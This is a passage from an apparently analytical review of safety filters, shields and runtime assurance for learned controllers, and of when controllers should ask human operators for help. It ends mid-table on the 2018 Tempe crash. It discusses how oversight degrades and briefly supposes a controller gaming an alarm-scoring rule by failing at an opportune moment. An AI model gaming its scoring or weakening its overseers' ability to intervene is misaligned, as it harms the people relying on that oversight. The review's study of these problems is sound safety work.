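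For the vehicle in the stopping example, a suitable margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, which is 15 − 10 = 5 metres at 10 m/s. Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and α is 0.3, so each step must leave at least 70% of the current margin. If the controller holds its speed, the margin shrinks by 1 metre per step. The first step takes it from 5 to 4 metres, which is allowed because the minimum is 3.5. The second takes it from 4 to 3, where the minimum is 2.8. A third step would leave 2, but the minimum is now 2.1, so the filter brakes at about 0.5 m/s², a tenth of full braking. It then brakes harder as the margin shrinks. With α = 1, the filter would do nothing until the margin was almost gone and then brake with full force.

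The filter mathematically guarantees that a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it, provided that the prediction f is accurate and that every state in the region has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. On a wet road where the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop. The calculated margin of 5 metres is then a shortfall of 1.7 metres, and the condition the filter enforces no longer ensures that the vehicle can stop in time.

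### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets the main controller run until a safety limit is near, then switches to a trusted backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, called the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks for imminent violations of the safety limits, a backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and a switch selects which command reaches the equipment. The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot.

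*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple switching rule. The monitor predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise, the backup's action replaces it.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, apply such a rule to balancing tasks, including a pendulum that has to stay upright. Their learned controller chooses how hard to push and also how long to wait before it looks again, because fewer updates save computation and communication. The monitor predicts the angle at the next look:

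q̂ = q + τ q̇ + ½ τ² q̈

Here q is the present angle, q̇ is its rate of change, q̈ is the acceleration that a simplified linear model predicts, and τ is the waiting time. If q̂ exceeds a threshold in either direction, the safety layer discards both of the controller's choices. It applies a standard backup controller, whose push is proportional to the deviation from balance, and sets the waiting time to its minimum. The threshold must leave the backup enough force to recover. For the pendulum, it is 1.9 degrees below the angle at which the backup would reach the motor's limit.

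Haroon and colleagues prove that a backup intervention never increases the system's *Lyapunov function*, a single number that measures how far the system is from balance, somewhat like stored energy. The proof assumes that the linear model holds, the motor is not at its limit, and a certain matrix condition is true. This result is narrower than a guarantee that the pendulum never falls. An extension covers the nonlinear system within a stated distance of balance. The matrix condition held for the pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a drone that moves in two dimensions.

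It failed for a drone moving in three dimensions, with 12 state variables. The learned controller still flew this drone in tests without triggering the backup. This is evidence that the controller was good, but not that the backup would have kept the drone safe under a worse one.

Haroon and colleagues also trained a controller with penalties for crossing the same threshold, but without a backup. Its violation rate reached 35 percent. Penalties alone had also failed in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiment.

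### A shield on simulated power grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a controller with a shield in two layers. The upper layer learns to propose changes to the grid. The lower layer simulates each proposal one step ahead, and if any line would exceed its limit, it rejects the proposal and normally does nothing. Malik trained the controllers on a small standard grid called Case14, tested them there with forced line outages, and then moved them to a larger grid without retraining. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours at the grid competition's five minutes per step.

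| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case14 with outages | Single-layer, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Case14 with outages | Single-layer with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Case14 with outages | Two-layer with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Single-layer, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without the two-layer design | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
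| Large grid | Two-layer, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-layer with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

Adding the shield to the single-layer controller tripled its survival time under outages, but peak loading still averaged 114 percent, above the 100 percent limit the shield was supposed to enforce. This is probably because an outage can overload a line before the controller does anything. Rejecting bad actions does not relieve that line, and neither does doing nothing.

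The two-layer controller did much better, but the shield blocked only one of its actions in every four episodes, so the controller itself probably accounts for most of the improvement. Malik did not report how the controller performed under outages without the shield. On the large grid, every version lasted all 200 steps, and the simplest version's peak loading was within one percentage point of the full system's. These results do not support his conclusion that a single-layer controller is insufficient for grid control.

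The preprint also has errors that reduce confidence in its figures. It gives the large grid 59 lines in one place and 118 buses, or connection points, in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It also still contains a note to insert the missing charts. Malik does acknowledge that looking one step ahead misses overloads that build up later.

### Correcting a racing driver

An automatic layer can also affect the person who shares the controls with it. *Safety with Agency* (Oh et al., 2025) tested this with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. The layer corrected human drivers rather than a learned controller, but an operator who has taken over manually while a safety filter stays active is in much the same position.

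Oh and colleagues compared two filters. The *last-resort filter* waits until the car is about to leave the safe region and then hands the steering and pedals entirely to a fallback policy. The *human-centred filter* steps in earlier and chooses an acceptable action close to the driver's own. Both use the same learned estimate of safety, V(x), which is the smallest distance to the track edge or another car that would occur from now on if the fallback policy drove as safely as it could. A related estimate, Q(x, u), gives the same quantity if the car first takes action u. The human-centred filter requires

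Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 V(x)

This is the barrier condition with α = 0.3. Reinforcement learning supplies Q and V, so the filter needs no equations for the car. But the safety proof applies only if the learned estimates are correct, which Oh and colleagues did not verify. When they let the filter search the full range of actions, its safety record was unsatisfactory, so they restricted the search to 2,000 actions on a line between the driver's choice and the fallback's.

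Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, then another five without help. Arrows on the screen showed each correction. With the human-centred filter, accidents fell almost to zero, significantly fewer than among unassisted drivers. Most of the benefit came from keeping cars on the track, and the reduction in collisions was not significant. Drivers with the human-centred filter also had fewer accidents than those with the last-resort filter, but not significantly fewer.

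The filters differed more clearly in how their corrections felt. The human-centred filter intervened during 30 percent of the driving time, compared with 20 percent for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was about 40 percent smaller. Its drivers reported significantly more control and a smoother ride than the last-resort filter's drivers did. Unassisted drivers reported the most control, though not significantly more than drivers with the human-centred filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise people's sense of control, but a comparison of 54 drivers could easily miss a moderate loss.

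Drivers who had used either filter may also have come to rely on it. They became slower in the last session, while the unassisted group continued to improve. These differences were not significant, and twenty minutes of driving is weak evidence about the effects of months of assistance.

### Cooling and water treatment

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google DeepMind's software controls the cooling of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible changes to the cooling would affect energy use, and the software discards any action in which it has low confidence. It checks the best remaining action against safety limits that the operators have defined. The local control system then checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch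 from AI control to conventional automation at any time. The company reported average energy savings of around 30 percent.

A later report, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), describes trials at two other facilities, which saved about 9 and 13 percent.

RL Core, a Canadian company founded by fellows of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), applies reinforcement learning to water treatment. According to Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), the company's engineers work with plant operators before launch to set hard limits on variables such as chemical concentrations, pump speeds and equipment stress. The controller then optimises within those limits, and the operators can overrule it. An RL Core engineer says some projects became 10 to 20 percent more efficient. The article gives no figures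 on blocked actions or emergencies.

These processes usually change slowly enough for an operator to take over. The automatic checks are useful mainly because there are so many decisions. A system that makes one every five minutes makes 288 a day, and few people would examine the last as carefully as the first.

### Hazards missing from the specification

People who want a human veto object that an automatic layer enforces only the rules somebody wrote down. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a standard example, a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they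 do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Georgescu and colleagues propose a shield that changes its specification during operation. A checker compares events with the written assumptions about the surroundings. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the controller, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change that makes the rules achievable again. It first weakens the assumptions. If that is not enough, it weakens the safety rules and builds a new shield from the result.

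The detection is valuable because it can show an operator exactly which assumption has failed. The automatic repair is harder to defend because, in the mine, it may have to choose between risking a flood and risking an explosion, and its success is then measured against whichever rule it kept. The checker also detects only what its variables describe, so it would raise no alarm about a repair crew that the specification leaves out.

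### Blocking too much

Safety layers can also be too cautious, because they must guard against the worst case their model allows. At 94 litres, the water tank's shield keeps the valve closed even if someone is drawing off a litre a second. Opening it would raise the level to only 97 if that outflow continued, but the outflow might stop. Better measurements or a more detailed model would let the shield permit more actions, but would require more computation.

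The same problem affects the switch to a backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that designers often use a fixed ellipsoid to approximate the states from which the backup can recover. Checking whether a state lies inside it is quick, but for nonlinear systems the ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states, so the system switches to the backup unnecessarily.

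A safety layer that only prevents harm may also prevent the work from getting done, because a robot can avoid every collision by standing still. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) therefore built a shield that also pushes a robot towards required goals, with a setting for how strongly it pushes. The robot mostly follows its learned policy at a low setting and heads for the goal more urgently at a high one, for example to a charging station when its battery is low. They tested this on a simulated robot in a grid. The setting can change during operation, which is useful but gives someone another decision to make.

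### Something safe to switch to

All these designs need a safe action that is still available when the layer intervenes. A slow vehicle can usually stop, but a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight. On a power grid, doing nothing may be dangerous, and even disconnecting customers did not help in the Iberian blackout.

A backup controller must also work from the states in which it takes over, but it may be well tested only near normal operation. Haroon and colleagues therefore switch to the backup before it reaches the limit of its motor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes another approach, in which the computer stores the most recent trajectory it has found to be safe. The system can return to that trajectory at any time, so nobody has to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe everywhere. This approach needs an accurate model and enough computing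 power to keep calculating such trajectories.

### What is left for the operator

Operators, working with engineers, still have to set the limits. They know which pump vibrates at high speed and which reading tends to drift. They also have to revise the limits when the equipment changes, since a braking model for new tyres will be wrong for worn ones.

Someone also has to decide when the learned controller may resume after a serious intervention. The Simplex architecture can switch back automatically once the system has recovered. But if the cause is still there, the controller may head for the same limit again, and control may pass back and forth. Requiring an operator's permission breaks this cycle and ensures that someone looks for the cause. This requirement is reasonable after the backup has shut down a pump or disconnected a line, but it would make no sense for a pendulum that needs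 a correction lasting a fraction of a second.

The hardest remaining task is dealing with whatever the specification omits, and the operator may get little warning, especially if the safety layer relies on the same sensors. People can also use remedies the controller lacks. When water and methane rise together, the pump controller can only switch the pump on or off, but an operator can order the miners out.

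## The view that the controller should ask for help sparingly and at the right time

An operator can order the miners out only after learning that water and methane are rising together. Supporters of a human veto expect the operator to notice this by watching. Others consider the operator's attention scarce, so they want the controller to request help when it is likely to need it and leave the operator free for other work in between.

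### When a request is worth its cost

The argument starts from the vigilance decrement. If nobody can watch a reliable machine closely for hours, a design that depends on constant watching is unsafe, even with a good stop button. Marot and colleagues suspect that constant supervision is physiologically impossible. They want software to warn operators when it has low confidence in its own actions, so that operators know when to take over and can therefore rely on an imperfect controller. Tjhay and colleagues also make grid software responsible for triggering the dispatcher's intervention.

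Requests use up attention too, so a request is worth sending only if

p × e × H > c

- p is the probability that the controller will fail without help.
- e is the chance that the operator, if called now, will prevent the failure.
- H is the damage a failure would do.
- c is the cost of the interruption, including the risk that the operator misses something else.

Suppose an overload has a 2 percent chance of causing a blackout that costs 1,000 units, and interrupting the operator costs 3. If an operator called 35 minutes ahead can prevent half of such blackouts, the request is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units, so the controller should send it. If a later call lets the operator prevent only one in twenty, the request is worth 1 unit, which is less than the cost of the interruption. Waiting usually gives the controller a better estimate of the blackout risk, but it makes the operator less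 likely to prevent the blackout.

Nobody has a good estimate of c. Researchers have mostly replaced it with a limit on how often the controller may ask.

### An attention budget on the power grid

The 2021 grid competition, "Learning to run a power network with trust", used an attention budget to limit how often the controller could ask for help. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the controller had to run a grid of 36 substations in three areas. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. When the controller expected to fail, it could send an alarm that named the area in trouble.

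Each alarm costs 1 unit of attention. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, and the controller cannot send an alarm with less than 1 unit left. Three alarms in a row therefore empty a full budget, and the next one has to wait until a whole unit has returned:

1 ÷ 1.5 = ⅔ of a day, or 16 hours.

An alarm raised when the budget is full does little to limit later alarms, because any further recovery would be lost anyway. But if only 1 unit is left, raising an alarm may leave the controller unable to warn anyone until the next day. The controller should therefore become more selective as its budget falls.

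A fixed limit on alarms is a useful exercise for designers but a crude model of a person. An operator who has answered three alarms can still hear a fourth, and a real control room should not block a blackout warning because the software has used up its allowance.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues give this formula for the score of an alarm sent m minutes ahead:

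100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

F was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 otherwise. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200. A week without failure scored 100, whatever alarms the controller had sent, so a needless alarm could lower the score only if the controller later ran short of budget. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid determined the rest.

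The two best controllers performed as follows over 24 simulated weeks:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than 1 unit left | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner saved its alarm budget by planning ahead. A neural network predicted how switching actions would affect the lines, and the controller searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. It sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up planned one step at a time and reacted to overloads more quickly. In one scenario, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget for another.

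Even the winner's warnings would have been hard to use. Blackouts cut some of its 24 runs short, so they total about 132 days. At 0.63 alarms a day, it sent roughly 80 alarms, but only five failures had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the controller may have been in real trouble before it recovered, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

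The alarms also tended to name the wrong area. The published scores fit the printed formula only if the fraction |35 − m| / 25 is squared. If the scores were computed that way, only one of the two controllers' nine valid alarms named the right area. Marot and colleagues concluded that the controllers were not selective enough about time or area. They added that some of the good timing was luck, because in two scenarios both controllers would probably have sent another alarm if they had had the budget.

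In the three failures without a valid warning, the winner's best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. Such late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. The controller could not predict when an attack would come, so judging its own confidence better might not have helped. An operator who had turned to other work would have faced these blackouts unprepared, about once every 44 days on this heavily attacked grid.

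A scoring rule for alarms can also create a loophole. A controller that has sent an alarm and is in serious trouble might score higher by failing at the ideal moment than by continuing to operate and failing later. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the failed scenarios and did not find it.

### Better controllers are harder to predict

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on 24 scenarios, each a month long. They paired each rule with a passive controller that took no action and with an active one that simulated remedies and carried them out. Neither controller completed any of the scenarios, so there were 24 failures to predict with each controller.

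| Alarm rule | Passive controller: failures predicted | Active controller: failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out of service and there is an overload | 14 | 10 |
| Also warn if losing another line would cause a severe overload | 21 | 13 |

For the passive controller, an overload with a line already out of service almost always leads to failure, because nobody will correct it. The active controller solves many of these problems itself, so a rule that raises an alarm in this situation uses its budget on false alarms. The remaining failures are complicated ones that a simple rule does not detect.

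This is a problem for the whole approach because, as a controller improves, it eliminates the failures that were easiest to foresee and has to predict the harder ones to know when to ask for help. Marot and colleagues suggest learning the alarm rule as well. The runner-up already had a learned component that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, but that component improved the alarm score in validation by only a few points.

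Later editions of the competition widened the task. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes an edition about grids with a low-carbon energy mix. The 2023 scoring software from the French grid operator, RTE (2023), combines scores for operation, "alerts" and the use of renewable energy. Artelys reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its controller led the 2023 ranking. Asking for help remained part of the test, but the score still came from software, not from an operator's response.

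### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a target rate

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem for robots that learn mainly by imitating a supervisor who takes control from time to time.

Earlier methods differed in who decided when the supervisor should take over. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor watches continuously and takes over at will. In SafeDAgger, a classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set threshold, and calls the supervisor if so. Control can then pass back and forth whenever the difference hovers around the threshold. LazyDAgger, which several of the same researchers published earlier in 2021, reduces this switching by returning control to the robot only once the difference has fallen well below the threshold.

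A difference between two actions is a poor measure of danger, however. A robot arm can take many routes through empty space, but a small deviation matters when it is threading a ring over a peg. ThriftyDAgger therefore makes two other estimates and uses them as follows:

1. *Novelty.* Five neural networks learn from different random samples of the supervisor's actions. In familiar situations they propose similar actions, so a large variance among their proposals indicates that the situation is new.
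2. *Risk.* Another network estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in state s, with a slight discount for delay. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a). It is high in places where the robot often gets stuck, even if they are familiar.
3. *Requesting help.* The robot calls the supervisor if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
4. *Returning control.* The robot takes over again when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

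The supervisor specifies a target rate α, the share of time steps at which they are willing to receive a request, and the algorithm sets these thresholds. With α = 0.01, the novelty and risk thresholds are the 99th percentiles of those estimates across all the states the robot has visited. The risk threshold for returning control is the median, so once risk has triggered a request, the supervisor keeps control until the risk is lower than in half of those states. The algorithm recalculates the thresholds after every attempt at the task.

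In a simulated test with a ring and a peg, novelty triggered requests for help on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent. Each rate was close to the 1 percent target, but together they were nearly twice the rate the supervisor had asked for.

A percentile also has no fixed relation to danger. If the robot improves until even its riskiest 1 percent of states are harmless, it still asks for help in them. If a tenth of its states are dangerous, most of those fall below the threshold and the robot doesn't ask. The target rate is based on how much interruption the operator will accept, and the controller may need more or less help than that.

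Unlike the grid's attention budget, the target does not limit requests at any given moment. If someone moves the peg, every state may look new, and the robot will keep asking for help until the algorithm updates its thresholds. This is safer than not asking, but the requests arrive all at once.

### Counting the cost of supervision

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

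C is the number of times the supervisor takes over, I is the average number of actions they perform each time, and L is the number of time steps lost in switching to the robot and back. Ten short interventions can be a greater burden than one long one because each intervention adds this switching time.

In the ring-and-peg test, each method trained a robot for 10,000 steps:

| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control | Success alone after training | Success with help after training |
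|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best robot, but the supervisor controlled it for 42 percent of the training. The target rate limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long each intervention lasts. Hoque and colleagues credit the robot's success to well-chosen requests, but it also learned from 56 percent more human actions than the HG-DAgger robot, counting the demonstrations that both started with. The extra data may explain part of the difference.

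Which method burdens the human least depends on L. ThriftyDAgger's total burden is 84L + 4,153 and HG-DAgger's is 124L + 1,705, so ThriftyDAgger's is lower only if L is above 61 steps. People in the team's user study took about two seconds per action, and at that speed 61 steps is about two minutes per handover. LazyDAgger's burden is lower than ThriftyDAgger's at any value of L, but its robot succeeded much less often.

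But the formula leaves out watching, which is the main burden HG-DAgger imposes. Its supervisor also had to watch the 8,295 steps that the robot performed itself. If watching a step is at least 30 percent as tiring as performing one, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less even when handovers take no time. The case for letting the robot ask for help depends largely on this percentage, which the experiment did not measure.

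Fleet-DAgger, a 2022 extension by some of the same researchers, assigns several supervisors to a larger group of robots according to priority. It measures the robots' reward per unit of human effort, which is a natural way to compare methods but counts effort only while someone is helping a robot.

### Ten people, three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots. When no robot needed help, participants played a card-matching memory game. A chime signaled them to stop playing and steer the robot that had requested help. If several robots requested help, their requests were queued. With HG-DAgger, participants didn't play the game because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. Everyone tried all four methods in random order.

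| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 percent more tasks than with the next best method, and participants found 58 percent more pairs. Participants also reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They found it difficult to keep track of three robots at once and were annoyed by SafeDAgger's repeated requests for help in very similar situations.

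This is good evidence that well-chosen requests disturb other work less, but it is little evidence about whether people can respond in time. Participants were told to switch to a robot as soon as it called, and each method took only 10 to 13 minutes. The simulator also paused until the person pressed a key, so a slow response could not cause an accident. A robot waiting in the queue lost time but did no damage, whereas an overloaded power line would have disconnected.

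On a real surgical robot, ThriftyDAgger routed a cable around four pegs in 12 of 15 attempts without human help, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger. With help, both succeeded every time. Fifteen attempts are too few to show that either method is better.

### Software that corrects the robot first

Since the middle of 2026, robotics researchers have built software that handles most interventions itself. They compare it with HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator with a joystick corrects a robot throughout its training.

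Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that most corrections in robot training do not prevent accidents. The operator usually steps in because the robot is making no progress. Their software therefore estimates V, the progress towards completing the task, which runs from 0 to 1. It predicts what the camera will show after the robot's next action and estimates V from this prediction. It then calculates

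R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in V at a recent step, ε is the expected progress per step, and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the robot has made no progress for ten steps. Ignoring γ, the sum is 0.2. If the task is 30 percent complete, R is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, but at 90 percent it is 0.02. A brief setback while the robot adjusts its grip has little effect, because the sum covers several steps.

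When R is high enough, the software searches its records for a similar failure and finds a later state from which that attempt went well. A separate policy then steers the robot towards a similar state. The researchers tested this on five tasks: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The operator's share of training steps fell from 34.3 percent with HIL-SERL to 14.6 percent, and the success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent. With only 20 test attempts per task, the rise in success could be due to chance. The fall in human intervention is much larger and occurred on every task.

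*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a system that uses fixed rules instead of learned estimates and needs a single demonstration of the task. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, the software guides it back, unless this would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten such corrections, the software stops correcting it.

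On six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 of 50 attempts. It needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of them. Learning to hang up a spoon took 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. These comparisons used fixed starting positions, which make it easier to follow one recorded path.

On the drawer task, a robot that kept receiving corrections improved for about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to over-reliance on the corrections, so a controller may come to depend on help much as an operator may on automation.

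In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let the software learn when to help. At each decision point, it can leave the robot's own policy in control, move the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program of prepared movements based on the objects' estimated positions. It uses a variant of Q-learning to estimate which choice will earn the most reward, after a small deduction for assistance. If the assistance works well, the software might never detect that the robot no longer needs it, so it withdraws all assistance at regular intervals and makes these periods longer when the robot does well.

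The results come from five tasks, with 60 test attempts on each:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

With UniIntervene++, software or a person assisted the robot during 56 percent of the training steps, and nearly all of this help came from software. In a task where the robot moved a ring, its own policy was in control 36 percent of the time at first and 91 percent by the end.

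AutoSERL did worse here than in its developers' own tests. In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper closed on nothing, and AutoSERL guided it, empty, along the rest of the demonstrated path. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again because its prepared program included that step. When Lin and colleagues removed this program on two tasks, the robot never succeeded at either. Much of the saving therefore depends on preparation by someone who understands the task, and the share of training steps under human control does not include that work.

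The share of steps that the operator controls also depends on the experiment. With HIL-SERL, the operator controlled 30.5 percent of the steps for wiping the whiteboard in the UniIntervene tests, but 63.1 percent in the UniIntervene++ tests. Both sets of tests came from the same university and used the same model of robot arm and the same kind of joystick. Differences in the set-up may explain some of the gap, but operators also differ in how long they wait before taking over from a struggling robot. A claim that a method reduces human intervention by 95 percent is therefore hard to apply to another laboratory.

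People still have several jobs in these systems. With AutoSERL, someone records the demonstration, chooses the recovery points and labels each attempt as a success or a failure. With UniIntervene and UniIntervene++, an operator must also be ready to take over when the software cannot recover or the robot enters an unsafe state.

### An operator who never tires

The main objection to this work is that most of the tests assume an operator who is always available and always understands the situation. The grid competition represented the operator as a number that recovered at the same rate day and night. The alarms did not lead to any help, so the tests could not show whether a warning 35 minutes ahead would have prevented a blackout. ThriftyDAgger was tested with real people, but they worked for only a few minutes in a simulator that paused until they responded.

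Marot and colleagues present their budget as a first model and say that future competitions could change the warning time. That would help if different operators need different amounts of time, but a new fixed time still would not show when a particular operator is overloaded. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the target rate, such as lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available. This would interrupt the night shift less, but the robots would also request less help, even though their tasks would be no safer at night. Measuring the operator's workload directly might allow a better adjustment.

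Liu and colleagues accept that operators tire and respond inconsistently, so they want to remove the need for continuous human intervention. This is convincing for routine corrections in training, since correcting a robot that has drifted off course for the hundredth time does not require a person's judgement.

This view is less convincing for safety. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. The software cannot be relied on to alert the operator to these failures, because its estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so someone still has to watch. The operator of UniIntervene++ would control the robot for 0.8 percent of the steps, or less than half a minute in an hour of training, and would spend the rest of the hour watching, much as people watched Mackworth's dial.

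## The view that human oversight cannot be counted on as a safety layer

Sceptics would design a system as if no one were supervising it, though they wouldn't necessarily remove the operator. They object to safety calculations that rely on a person to catch the controller's mistakes, because they think automation that makes mistakes rare also makes people worse at catching them.

### The tasks automation leaves to people

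Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who thought operators were unreliable automated as much as they could and left the operator the tasks they didn't know how to automate. Those tasks were usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

Taking over a process requires practice. An experienced operator brings it to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched for years may have lost this skill. If the process then starts to swing, they may not be able to tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy control. They also need more skill than usual, because people normally take over when something is already wrong.

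An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this feel. In the running example, the line disconnects after 15 minutes.

She cites Mackworth's research to argue that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and takes more factors into account than they can, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is especially true of a learned controller, because a neural network offers no chain of reasoning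 to follow.

Bainbridge's paper relies on other people's research and overstates how far attention declines, since Mackworth's participants still caught most of the signals after the first half hour. Her warning that operators will lose their skills is harder to test because the damage may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors will not have. An automated grid controller could therefore have a good record for years while its supervisors still remember how to do the work themselves.

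### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley describes an *automation conundrum* in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice a failure and take over successfully. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a loss of vigilance and situation awareness.

Suppose, for illustration, that a controller fails once every 100 hours and its operator misses one failure in ten, so there is an accident every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the controller ten times more reliable. If the operator still missed one failure in ten, there would be an accident every 10,000 hours, but if the operator now misses half of them, there is one every 2,000 hours. The improved system is still twice as safe, so the conundrum is not an argument against reliable automation. But engineers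 would overestimate the system's safety if they assumed that the operator would catch the same share of failures as with the earlier version.

### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where operators shared control with automation but public attention focused on the operators' errors. Saghafian and colleagues see the same tendency in the systems they reviewed, where operators remain responsible for the outcome even though they are less involved and understand less.

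If this view is right, an ineffective overseer can make a system more dangerous than no overseer would, because a company that can blame the operator after an accident has less reason to fix the design.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human overseer. The same objection applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify how often they must succeed.

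Green focuses mainly on decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge has far more time to decide than someone supervising a vehicle, but more time alone does not guarantee good oversight. Studies have found that people still follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's records and cameras. The report does not say that Uber used reinforcement learning, but the vehicle's operator had the same job as the supervisor of a learned controller.

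| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
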